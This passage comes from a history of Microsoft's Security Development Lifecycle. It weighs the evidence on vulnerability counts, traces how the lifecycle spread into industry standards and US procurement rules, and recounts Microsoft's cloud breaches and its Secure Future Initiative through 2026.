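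SQL Server is a real example of a product with a low count that still had flaws. In April 2008 *SQL Server Security Vulnerabilities* (Webb, 2008) repeated Jones's finding that SQL Server 2000 had gone without a bulletin since January 2004 and that SQL Server 2005 had never had one. A few months later Microsoft's *Security Bulletin* announced fixes for flaws in both versions and in the older SQL Server 7.0. Those flaws had been there throughout the years without bulletins. Four years without a bulletin is still impressive for a product that Slammer had exploited, and it probably means that the obvious flaws were gone.

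The comparisons also lack a control group. Microsoft didn't build a version of Vista without the SDL, and compilers, attackers and the market for vulnerabilities all changed between 2001 and 2007. Comparing Microsoft with its rivals doesn't solve the problem. In a study that Microsoft sponsored, SQL Server on Windows Server 2003 had 63 security issues in a year, against 116 for the free database MySQL on Red Hat's Linux. But Internet News pointed out that the code-analysis firm Coverity had found fewer defects in MySQL than in commercial competitors.

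### Whether flaws run out

If researchers keep finding and fixing flaws, a product should eventually have few left. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested this in 2005 with a standard model from reliability engineering. A release starts with *N* flaws, and people find each remaining flaw at a constant rate *b*. The number they find per unit of time is then

rate = N b e^(−bt)

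Reports fall off quickly if *b* is large, but if it is very small, the curve stays almost flat for years, and nobody can tell a huge stock of vulnerabilities that is slowly shrinking from one that isn't shrinking. Rescorla found no convincing decline for Windows NT 4.0 or for two of the three other systems he studied. He could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

Rescorla then asked whether a researcher who finds a flaw does any good by disclosing it. Disclosure leads to attacks on people who haven't patched, at a cost of *C*pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, an attacker may find the flaw independently, with probability *p*, and exploit it in secret first, at an additional cost of *C*priv. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

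*p* (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, *p* has to exceed 80 percent. When there are very many flaws, two people will rarely find the same one, so *p* is low and the condition is not met.

Rescorla's argument is much weaker against the SDL than against patching. When a company removes a flaw before release, no customers are running the flawed program, so the fix causes no public attacks unless an older version contains the same flaw. Rescorla's assumption that different people are unlikely to find the same flaw is also doubtful. Ozment (2005) presented data on rediscovery to refute it.

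Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), ran a more careful test on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the version in which each had entered the code. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began in May 1998. Developers fixed 55 of them in the first seven release periods and 32 in the next eight. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that these old flaws were being reported less often, but the decline was slow, and the flaws' median lifetime was at least 2.6 years. They could not measure how much effort went into looking for flaws, and they acknowledged that counting some bundled fixes as one might exaggerate the decline.

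Old code in OpenBSD accounted for 62 percent of the vulnerabilities and 61 percent of the lines, so by this measure it was no worse than new code. But at Microsoft, Howard had found that age was the best predictor of flaws. OpenBSD's developers had searched their whole system for flaws before the study began, which may explain the difference. People had also had less time to find flaws in the new code.

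In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both became less vulnerable, but the developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. Vulnerability counts can therefore fall through years of repair without any improvement in how people write software, which the SDL was meant to change.

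First-year counts have a further weakness. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, examined the time from a version's release to the disclosure of its fourth vulnerability. Pendleton (2013), in *Familiarity breeds contempt*, explained that they found a "honeymoon" after release, during which attackers are still learning how the new code works. One would expect the opposite, because nobody has yet found the easy flaws in new software. Vista fits this pattern, with 12 fixes in its first half-year and 24 in its second, but XP had 36 and then 29, so the honeymoon can't account for the whole difference between them.

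### The same test on several versions

The security researcher Dan Kaminsky made a fairer comparison by fuzzing several versions of Office in the same way. Lipner wrote in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that Kaminsky found 126 exploitable vulnerabilities in Office 2003 and seven potential ones in Office 2010. Neither bundling nor a loss of interest among researchers can explain the drop. But Microsoft had fuzzed Office heavily by then, so Kaminsky was testing for the kind of flaw the company had become best at finding. His test shows little about design errors, which rarely make a program crash.

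Flaws reported in different versions during the same period also provide evidence. According to Microsoft's *Improvements in office security*, two earlier versions of Word had 11 and 12 CVE entries after the start of 2007, while Word 2007 had two. For PowerPoint, the count fell from five to one. Microsoft checks whether flaws reported in an old version also exist in the new one, so the new version's unpopularity skews this comparison less than it would skew one across different years. Office's developers were also doing far more than the SDL required, running about as many fuzzing tests in a single weekend as it required for a product's entire development.

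Kaminsky's test and the Word figures are the best evidence that the code itself improved. But some of the improvement came from removing old flaws, and neither result measures how many new ones the programmers were still adding.

### Harder exploitation

Vista's security bulletins contain some evidence that flaws did less damage. A Microsoft director told Computerworld readers through his blog that by January 2008 Microsoft had issued 23 bulletins for Vista and said in 12 of them that the impact was lower for people who ran Windows without administrator rights. A count of vulnerabilities would not show this benefit.

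In March 2011 Microsoft published its *SDL Progress Report*, covering 2004 to 2010. A large part of it dealt with defenses such as address randomization (ASLR). Microsoft checked 41 popular applications and found that 34 percent fully supported ASLR, 46 percent partly, and 20 percent not at all, according to Threatpost's *Microsoft Cites Progress in SDL Report, Advocates More Adoption of ASLR, DEP*. Every browser in the survey supported it, but only 30 percent of browser plug-ins did. One plug-in at a predictable address can give an attacker a way around the browser's own protection. The survey measured how widely developers used ASLR, not how many attacks it stopped.

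Infection rates come closer to what customers care about. In February 2011 Microsoft stopped older versions of Windows from automatically running programs on USB drives. That December it reported that infections relying on this feature, called Autorun, had fallen by 59 percent on XP and 74 percent on Vista compared with 2010. Because the change turned off a feature that worked as designed rather than fixing a coding error, the drop is good evidence for secure defaults but not for fewer flaws.

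Microsoft's security report for the first half of 2013 found that Windows XP machines encountered malware about as often as Windows 8 machines but were about six times as likely to become infected. The similar exposure makes it less likely that XP users were simply more careless. But Windows 8 came with antivirus software, and many infections begin when someone opens a malicious file, so the SDL can't explain the whole difference.

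Another measure is the share of flaws that attackers exploit. In February 2019 Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, showed at the company's BlueHat conference in Israel that Microsoft was patching more vulnerabilities each year while attackers were exploiting fewer of them within 30 days of the patch. This is consistent with exploits having become harder to write. Attackers may also have moved to stolen passwords and deceptive e-mails, but they would have had less reason to move if software had remained as easy to exploit as in 2003.

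The same ratio is misleading for 2026. The share of vulnerabilities that Microsoft marked as exploited fell from about 2 percent in 2025 to about 0.4 percent in the first 11 months of 2026, but only because the company found many more flaws. Exploitation has probably become easier, at least for attackers with a strong AI model, judging by Mythos Preview's success in exploiting flaws that Microsoft had considered unlikely targets.

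### Seventy percent memory-safety flaws

Miller's talk is better known for reporting that about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities to which Microsoft assigned a CVE each year were memory-safety flaws. These are errors, such as buffer overflows, that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. The share had stayed near that level since 2006, despite the banned functions, annotations, analysis tools and fuzzing that the SDL required.

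Memory-safety flaws can remain 70 percent of a company's flaws even if the total falls from 100 to 10. But Microsoft's yearly totals were rising, so the number of memory-safety flaws found each year was rising too.

Return-address overflows like Aleph One's, which the ban on certain functions and the /GS check had targeted, had almost disappeared from Microsoft's bulletins. Other memory errors had replaced them, such as "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The SDL was good at eliminating specific mistakes, but C and C++ allow many others.

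OpenBSD is also written largely in C, but memory errors make up a smaller share of its security fixes. Collicutt's *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs* classified 12 of 42 fixes, or 29 percent, as memory errors. This is one person's classification of a small sample, but it suggests that careful programming in C can bring the share below 70 percent but can't eliminate memory errors.

### What the AI discoveries of 2026 reveal

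Windows and Office had been subject to the SDL for 22 years when AI drove a tenfold surge in patches in 2026. Whatever the SDL achieved, many flaws remained. The low counts of flaws in earlier years reflected the limits of human searchers at least as much as the quality of the code.

In 2007 Howard wrote that no product would ever reach zero vulnerabilities, partly because researchers keep inventing new kinds of attack. In October 2003, for example, Microsoft fixed a flaw in the web version of Outlook. The following March a security firm described a new, related attack technique, and six months later Microsoft had to patch the same product again.

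The surge is much weaker evidence about whether the SDL reduced the number of new flaws, because the answer depends on when the flaws entered the code. If most of them date from before 2004, Microsoft's programmers may have become much more careful, but the searches of old code that the SDL also required failed. If most are recent, training, banning functions and threat modeling prevented far fewer flaws than Microsoft believed. Even then, the SDL might have helped, since nobody knows how many flaws the same programmers would have written without it.

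There is some evidence that AI models find very old flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The flaw was about as old as the code with which Ozment and Schechter began their study, and had survived decades of review by developers known for their care. However, one case can't establish the typical age of Microsoft's flaws.

Microsoft's monthly lists name the versions each flaw affects, but not the date it entered the code. A flaw that affects both Windows Server 2016 and Windows Server 2025 is probably at least ten years old, so an outsider could estimate a minimum age for many flaws. Microsoft could date flaws much more precisely from its records of every change to the code. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) applied survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers use to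 study how long patients live, to the lifetimes of vulnerabilities in software projects. The same method could show whether code written under the SDL has fewer flaws than older code of the same size, once AI has searched both equally thoroughly.

Microsoft could also estimate how many flaws remain by comparing independent searches, as biologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many they catch again. Suppose one AI system finds 400 flaws in a program, another finds 300, and 60 are on both lists. The second system has found 15 percent of the flaws the first one found. If it has found the same share of all flaws, the program has 2,000, of which 1,360 are still unknown. The true number would probably be higher, because both systems tend to find the easy flaws first.

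## How the lifecycle spread to other companies, standards and procurement rules, from 2006

Other companies began copying the SDL before anyone had good evidence that it worked. Howard and Lipner described it in a 2006 book, *The Security Development Lifecycle*. Microsoft first released the process publicly in 2007, and free tools followed in 2008. People downloaded the guidance more than a million times, according to Windows Central's *From a Bill Gates memo to an industry practice*, which retells Microsoft's own history of the program. The download count is better evidence of interest in the SDL than of its use.

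Staff who changed jobs also spread the methods. Window Snyder, who had worked on the security of Windows XP Service Pack 2, took charge of security at Mozilla in 2006. Lipner later became executive director of SAFECode, a group that Microsoft, the storage company EMC and other technology firms founded in 2007 to share secure development practices.

### Why other companies copied it

EMC's reasons are the best documented. The founder of its product security practice, who joined in 2002, described them in a 2012 post now on the website of Dell, which bought EMC in 2016. According to the post, EMC had "a much smaller target on its back than Microsoft", so it could wait and see what worked. When it introduced its own SDL in 2006, it could buy code-analysis tools and use a public catalog of common weaknesses. Microsoft had needed to invent parts of both for itself.

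EMC also changed the process. Because its customers had to comply with regulations, its internal standard covered the security features those customers needed as well as the tasks developers had to perform. For threat modeling, EMC compiled a library of known threats and applied them to the parts of a data flow diagram, though such a library covers only the threats that someone has already added.

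Adobe and Cisco adopted the SDL too. Adobe needed it urgently because by 2009 attackers were heavily exploiting Reader and Flash. Microsoft had good reason to help, since a flaw in Flash could give an attacker control of a Windows PC even if Windows itself was well written.

Microsoft's supporters also argued that the SDL saved money, citing a 2010 Aberdeen Group estimate that a single security incident cost about $300,000 to fix. At that price, a program costing $3 million a year would break even if it prevented ten incidents a year, but the estimate does not show how many incidents such a program prevents.

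### BSIMM and SAMM

By 2008 enough companies had security programs for outsiders to compare them. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which the security company Black Duck now runs, started that year with interviews at nine large firms. The interviewers listed 110 activities they found, such as reviewing code or training developers. Later versions covered many more firms and adjusted the list.

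OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which sets out what a company should do. Synopsys (2017), which ran BSIMM at the time, called SAMM and Microsoft's SDL "prescriptive" and BSIMM "descriptive".

The difference affects how to read their scores. Both models sort activities into three levels. In SAMM, a higher level means a more mature practice, so a company might progress from a rough list of threats to a standard method for all its teams. In BSIMM, the level depends on how many firms carry out an activity, and level 3 means that few do. BSIMM records what firms do and not how many flaws they ship, and an activity may be common because it is inexpensive. Black Duck's datasheet, *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, nevertheless calls the model a "what works" report.

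The latest edition, BSIMM16, covers 111 organizations with 223,700 developers and about 91,200 applications, according to Black Duck (2026). The table shows how many firms in the last three editions had release checks and threat modeling.

| Activity | BSIMM14 (130 firms) | BSIMM15 (121 firms) | BSIMM16 (111 firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has security checkpoints | 118 (91%) | 109 (90%) | 100 (90%) |
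| Enforces them and tracks exceptions | 71 (55%) | 72 (60%) | 71 (64%) |
| Requires a security sign-off before release | 77 (59%) | 69 (57%) | 62 (56%) |
| Reviews security features (basic threat modeling) | 108 (83%) | 99 (82%) | 89 (80%) |
| Analyzes designs by a defined process | 35 (27%) | 37 (31%) | 35 (32%) |

Nearly every firm has checkpoints, but Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) counts a firm as having them even if its security staff only collect test results and give an opinion. The stricter definition requires every project to meet the conditions or obtain an exception, as at Microsoft, and more than a third of the firms in BSIMM16 don't do this. In threat modeling, most firms check whether a design has the security features it needs, but fewer than a third have a defined process that people outside the security team could follow, as Microsoft had tried to create with STRIDE.

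The number of firms that enforce their checkpoints hardly changed, but their share rose from 55 to 64 percent because the sample shrank. The firms in the sample also change, with 23 joining and 23 leaving for BSIMM14 alone, so a difference between editions may reflect who took part.

The sample is also far from typical. BSIMM began with firms "known to be highly effective" at software security, and later participants chose to have their programs assessed. For an early edition, the interviewers spoke to the executive in charge of the program, according to InformIT. That executive had some reason to present it well. The practices are probably much rarer among companies generally. In a survey by the Ponemon Institute (2016) that appears to cover the car industry, only 24 percent of respondents said their teams used threat modeling or a similar assessment. That survey is ten years old and covers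 an industry that came late to software security, so it can't show how large the gap is today.

### From company practice to standard

Standards bodies turned these practices into requirements that a customer could put in a contract. ISO/IEC 27034, an international standard for application security, first appeared in 2011. An organization that follows it keeps a library of security controls, each with a way to verify that a team has carried it out. The organization sets a target level of trust for each application, which determines the controls that apply. An annex uses Microsoft's SDL as a worked example, and Microsoft declared in 2013 that the SDL conformed to the standard.

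The 2018 standard IEC 62443-4-1 applies to makers of industrial control products, such as the devices that run pumps and power stations. It requires threat models, secure coding, security testing and a process for updates. Independent auditors can certify a manufacturer against it. Preventing flaws is especially valuable in this industry because plants keep equipment for decades and can't easily stop it to install a patch.

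The most influential of these documents in the United States is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as a white paper in April 2020. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) was the first full version. The draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) links each task to earlier sources, including the SDL, BSIMM, SAMM and both international standards. In May 2026 NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed version 1.1 as final.

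The draft's wording shows what became of three of the SDL's tasks.

| SDL task | Task in the framework | What it kept | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threats to every new feature and to the whole product, and sign off the models | "Use forms of risk modeling" to help assess the software's security risk (PW.1.1) | A search for threats during design | A set method, coverage of every feature and the signatures |
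| Train engineers every year and show managers the attendance figures | "Provide role-based training" and review it periodically (PO.2.2) | Training for everyone whose work affects security | The yearly deadline and the figures |
| Pass a Final Security Review by a team outside the product group | "Define criteria for software security checks" and track them (PO.4.1) | Agreed criteria for judging the software | Outsiders who can hold up a release |

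The third loss is the most serious because security staff who cannot delay a release can only advise. Another task, PW.2.1, asks for a design review by someone who did not work on the design, but a company may use an automated process instead. Recording approvals and exceptions appears only in the framework's examples, which are all optional.

Booth and colleagues worded the framework generally to suit companies of any size and any kind of software, and wrote that it was not a checklist. This avoids the box-ticking that Lipner had warned about. One suggested example is to measure what training achieves, which improves on counting attendance. But two companies can both truthfully say they follow the framework when one does far more than the other. That became a practical problem once the government asked suppliers to sign a statement about following it.

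### The federal attestation

In December 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had hidden a back door in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, which many federal agencies used. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order that told NIST to issue guidance on secure development and told agencies to buy software that followed it. NIST's guidance on testing code put threat modeling first among six kinds of technique, according to Dark Reading's *NIST Brings Threat Modeling into the Spotlight*.

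In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies manage their spending, ordered them to obtain a signed statement from software suppliers. The White House approved a standard form in March 2024, as MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* recounts. The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attested that it:

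- developed and built the software in secure environments;
- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy;
- kept records of where the code and components came from, as far as feasible;
- used automated tools or similar processes to look for vulnerabilities, including before each release, and had a way to handle those that it or others found.

These points suited a government worried about another breach like the one at SolarWinds, in which attackers had tampered with the company's software build process. None of the points covered threat modeling, the SDL's top priority.

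In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden tried to strengthen the system with an executive order. It called for adding the requirement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government contracts, and for CISA to check a sample of the statements against evidence. President Trump withdrew that plan in a June 2025 order. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many in the industry took this as a sign that the new administration disliked the form. But Trump also asked NIST in the same order to update the framework, which led to the December draft.

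On January 23, 2026, OMB's director ended the general requirement. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) called it "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set security policies that match their own risks. They may keep using the form and may require suppliers to provide a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components.

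Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, disagreed about the burden. He wrote that any company with a mature program would almost certainly meet the requirements already and only had to state that it did. His main complaint had been that the form covered too little of the framework. His view is more credible because industry groups rarely defend rules that bind their members, but SAFECode mainly represents large companies, and a small supplier might have found the form harder. Lipner also feared that each agency would now write its own requirements and that suppliers would spend time on paperwork instead of security. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster also expected more uncertainty for sellers.

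Vought was right that the requirement was unproven, but it had applied for less than two years, too short for any effect on the number of flaws to show. Some evidence suggests that the requirement changed what companies did. In BSIMM16, nearly 30 percent more organizations produced bills of materials than in the previous edition, when 25 of 121 did. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) attributes the growth to the US attestation rules, although the company's press release also credits European law. The report came out in the same month that OMB withdrew the rules.

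### Judging process instead of results

All of these standards assess how a company works and not how secure its software is. An auditor of the flawed animated cursor code, for example, would have found that Microsoft's team had done all the required fuzzing.

The usual reply is that buyers can inspect a process before they buy, but they can't see its results until someone, possibly an attacker, finds the flaws. Vulnerability counts are also a poor measure of results. A process standard therefore helps buyers somewhat with Anderson's used-car problem.

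The attestation form helps only if a careless company can't make the same claim as a careful one. If a false attestation would earn a supplier $1 million in profit and the government has a 2 percent chance of detecting it, the penalty must exceed $50 million to make lying unprofitable. If inspections raise the chance to 20 percent, the penalty need only exceed $5 million. Federal law punishes knowingly false statements, but hardly anyone was checking the attestations, so the inspections that Trump canceled would probably have made the form more useful than additional questions would have.

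Certification under IEC 62443-4-1 is stronger in this respect because an auditor examines the evidence, though the manufacturer pays for the audit, as vendors did under the Common Criteria. AI may also make results easier to judge before a purchase. A large buyer could have a model search competing products for flaws and compare suppliers by what it finds. This would work best if suppliers let buyers see the source code.

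### Small firms and open-source projects

Little is known about how widely small companies have adopted these practices. The organizations in BSIMM16 average about 2,000 developers each. In BSIMM14, the average firm had 3.9 security specialists for every 100 developers. At that ratio, a company with ten developers would have less than half a specialist. Booth and colleagues wrote that the framework suits producers of any size but takes security expertise to put into practice, which such a company lacks. They referred beginners to Microsoft's simplified SDL and to a talk by Lipner on doing the work cheaply. In Microsoft's tenth-anniversary article, Lipner advised starting with the tools that address the problems a company has already had.

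Procurement rules are hard to apply to open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, because there may be no supplier to sign anything. The federal form exempted open-source programs that agencies obtained free of charge directly from the project. NIST has left for future work the question of how to apply its framework to open source.

The surveys mostly cover companies that use open-source code. In BSIMM15, 79 percent of firms identified the open-source components in their products, but only 45 percent controlled the risks, for example by limiting developers to approved versions. Those figures don't measure how the projects themselves work, and a project can be careful without a formal process. OpenBSD's developers were known for their care years before any of these standards existed.

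## Microsoft's cloud breaches and its second security drive, 2014 to 2026

The SDL and the standards based on it mainly concern how a vendor builds software. By the 2010s Microsoft was also running much of its software for customers in the cloud. Attackers broke into that cloud, and investigators asked whether the company still put security first.

### The end of the Trustworthy Computing group

In September 2014 Microsoft dissolved the separate group that had run Trustworthy Computing. SecurityWeek reported that some of its staff were among the 2,100 employees Microsoft laid off that month, and that most of the others moved to the cloud division or the legal department. Scott Charney, the group's head, said he had designed the change. In a Microsoft post (2014), he wrote that security processes made for boxed products on a three-year cycle "are not sufficient" for online services that change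 constantly and face attacks by governments. He argued that moving his staff into the division that built the cloud would speed up decisions. The team kept company-wide responsibility for the SDL and for Operational Security Assurance, a similar program for running online services.

One critic, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft kills off its Trustworthy Computing Group*, thought the public would see this as Microsoft killing the initiative. The critic acknowledged huge improvements in security but thought Trustworthy Computing had probably never been much more than marketing and lobbying. A more hopeful observer argued in eWeek's *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* that security staff have more influence inside the business, where they can take part from the start instead of asking for changes later.

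Former employees' accounts support the critics' worry, though they don't show that the reorganization was to blame. Several people who had worked at the response center told the news organization ProPublica that Gates's memo had transformed the company at first, but that the center's influence later declined. Nate Warfield, who worked there for four years from 2016, called Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, "the Wild West". He said people won promotions for releasing new features, not for fixing security bugs. In 2001 the center had kept a list of product groups' excuses for not fixing flaws. Childs, another former member, said the center was later so short of staff that people there learned to look for ways to mark a report "won't fix".

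### A warning before SolarWinds

Andrew Harris, a Microsoft security specialist, ran into this attitude after investigating a break-in at a technology company in 2016. He found a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a program that let employees log in once to use both their company's own servers and the cloud. AD FS issued each user a token stating who they were and signed it with a secret key. Cloud services accepted any token with the right signature, so an attacker who broke into the AD FS server and copied the key could forge tokens for anyone in the company and leave almost no trace.

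The response center declined to act because an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server. Harris then asked the managers of Microsoft's login products to tell customers to turn off the single login until the company had a better solution. By his account, a manager replied that a public warning would alert attackers and might lose Microsoft a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. The single login was also an advantage over a competitor, Okta. Harris left in August 2020, months before the SolarWinds attack became public. The Russian hackers behind the attack had used the weakness he identified to steal data from federal agencies, including the one that maintains US nuclear weapons.

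Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, but said its assessment of the issue had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". That defense has some merit, since any system of signed tokens fails once a thief has the key. But customers who knew of the risk could have turned off the feature or guarded the server more closely. The evidence for the managers' reasons comes mostly from Harris, who now works for a competitor, although three colleagues remembered him complaining at the time.

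Harris had identified the threat and mapped out the attack on a whiteboard. It used a forged login, which is a form of spoofing, the first threat in STRIDE. But millions of people already used AD FS, so Microsoft had no release to delay.

### How spies read officials' mail in 2023

In the next major breach, the stolen key was Microsoft's own. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts that the US government set up in 2022, investigated it. The attack unfolded as follows, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024):

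1. In 2016 Microsoft created a key for signing the tokens of consumer accounts. It meant to retire the key in March 2021. But staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and they stopped in 2021 after this work contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no alarm for keys that were too old.
2. A Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft could not tell the Board how or when.
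3. A consumer key should not have opened business or government mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun to publish the valid keys for both kinds of account in one place, without properly updating the code that had to tell them apart. Its mail service therefore accepted tokens for business accounts that carried a consumer signature.
4. From May 2023 the group forged tokens and read the mail of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.
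5. On June 15 the State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail, and they alerted Microsoft the next day. The department paid for a premium license that recorded every access to a mailbox, and its staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag anything out of the ordinary.

The Commerce Department had no premium license. Microsoft turned on the extra logging once it knew about the attack, but it could not supply the earlier records because it had never collected them. Even a customer with the license might have missed the attack, since few organizations analyzed this log in detail.

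Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key. Its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, published in September 2023, named a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved after a failure, as the most probable source. Microsoft soon realized that it had found no dump containing the key, and admitted this to the Board in November. It did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. For six months, customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found the cause and could prevent another theft.

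### The Board's verdict

The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, the spies could not have used it in 2023. Without the error in checking tokens, they could have read only consumer mail.

The Board also found that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Where possible, Google kept a database of the credentials it issued, so it could spot a forged one even if the signature was valid. Amazon's system signed each request in a way that authorized only that one action.

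In its report, the Board quoted Gates's instruction to choose security over features and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It urged the company to consider delaying new features across its cloud and other products until it had made substantial security improvements. Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys supports this judgment, because it put avoiding further outages ahead of security. But the Board had studied one breach in depth, which is limited evidence about a whole company's culture. Board member Robert Joyce was less critical, writing in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to clear away outdated technology and improve its basic security.

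Microsoft suffered another breach during the Board's review. In January 2024 it disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had read corporate e-mail, including senior executives'. The hackers had guessed the password of an old test account that required no second proof of identity. In March Microsoft added that they had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The Board did not investigate this breach, but saw it as another sign that Microsoft had not made security enough of a priority.

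Competition explains part of the drift. Microsoft was trying to catch up with Amazon in the cloud, and Harris's former boss told ProPublica that customers tend to keep the product they choose first. Anderson had described the same race for market share in 2001. But Amazon and Google faced the same competition and protected their logins better. Microsoft also had older systems to protect, including a consumer login system it had designed more than 20 years earlier, whereas Amazon and Google had built their clouds from scratch.

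### What the lifecycle missed

Most of the failures behind these breaches happened after release, while Microsoft was running its services. Microsoft failed to replace a key, close an old test account, and check the laptop of an engineer who had joined through an acquisition. Storm-0558 used that laptop to enter Microsoft's network in 2021, and Microsoft suspects a connection with the stolen key but has no proof. A review of the mail program's code would have revealed none of these problems. The logs were missing because Microsoft had decided to charge for them.

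The SDL should, however, have caught the error in checking tokens. It was a design flaw at a trust boundary between two login systems, which is where engineers using Microsoft's threat modeling method are supposed to look for flaws.

The cloud also makes a single mistake far more damaging. Code Red had to infect servers one by one, and a patch blocked it. The stolen key could open essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's mail service, and customers could not prevent this by securing their own machines. Charney had recognized in 2014 that the old processes were not enough, and Microsoft already had a program for operational security, so the company can't plausibly say that nobody had thought of the problem.

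### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched its second company-wide security drive, the Secure Future Initiative, on November 2, 2023. In the launch e-mail to employees, Microsoft (2023) promised to automate threat modeling, use more memory-safe languages, move signing keys into protected hardware and replace them automatically, and halve the time it took to deal with cloud vulnerabilities. The Russian hackers broke into the test account later that month.

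After the Board's report, Microsoft expanded the program. Its *Security above all else* (2024) set out 28 objectives under six pillars: identities and secrets; tenants (the separate environments that hold each organization's accounts and data) and production systems; networks; engineering systems; threat detection; and response. Many required 100 percent coverage.

In May 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella told all employees in *Prioritizing security above all else* that if they had to choose between security and another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security." This could mean putting security ahead of new features or continued support for old systems. Gates had given much the same instruction, but Nadella also tied part of senior executives' pay to progress in security, though the announcement gave no percentage. Executives were to review progress every week and the board every quarter.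 Microsoft later made security part of every employee's evaluation, according to *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*.

By April 2025, the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to work for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is 374,000 months of work, compared with about 17,000 for the Windows halt of 2002, when 8,500 people worked for two months.

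This table lists the failures of 2023 and 2024 alongside Microsoft's remedies. The figures come from TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*, Microsoft's November 2025 list of results, and Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), which summarizes the July 2026 progress report.

| Failure | Remedy | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| An old key remained valid | Hardware creates, stores and automatically replaces keys | In place for the public and US government clouds in 2024 |
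| The mail service accepted the wrong kind of key | Services check tokens with one standard code library | Over 94% of tokens for business logins within Microsoft (November 2025) |
| A test account needed only a password | Logins require a second proof that resists phishing | 99.97% of pairs of users and devices (July 2026) |
| Nobody removed old systems | Microsoft deletes unused applications | 1.4 million deleted (July 2026) |
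| Records of access were missing | Services keep security logs in a standard format | Over 72% of services (November 2025) |

Automatic key replacement directly fixes one cause of the 2023 theft. The other figures measure how widely Microsoft has applied a protection, and high percentages can be misleading because an attacker needs only one gap. If Microsoft had 500,000 pairs of users and devices, the remaining 0.03 percent would be 150 unprotected pairs. The standard library now lets Microsoft correct an error in one place, but an error there affects nearly every service.

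Microsoft has made slower progress on the full list of objectives than its best figures suggest. According to its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), Microsoft had reached its target on three objectives, was close on three more and had made significant progress on another twelve. If the list still has about 28 objectives, about ten are in none of these groups, more than two years after Microsoft set the objectives.

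### What has gone wrong since

In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft had released patches on July 8, but they did not fully fix the flaws, and it began issuing emergency updates on July 20. The attackers stole cryptographic keys that they could use to get back into a server even after it was patched, so customers had to replace the keys as well as install the updates. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, and researchers found hundreds of compromised servers.

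The attack did not affect the cloud version of SharePoint, so it is weak evidence against the Secure Future Initiative's work on Microsoft's own systems. It is stronger evidence that Microsoft still released incomplete fixes, as it had for the animated cursor flaw in 2005.

That same month ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to maintain cloud systems for the Defense Department. Microsoft defended the program as "tightly monitored" but ended the practice.

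In March 2026 ProPublica described a long dispute over GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. FedRAMP, the program that reviews cloud services for federal agencies, had asked in 2020 for diagrams of how data moved through the service and where it was encrypted. Reviewers agreed to start with the mail service alone. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still had no adequate diagram and ended the talks in October 2023. A new team tried again in 2024 and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved the service that December, with a warning to agencies, largely because so many of them already used it.

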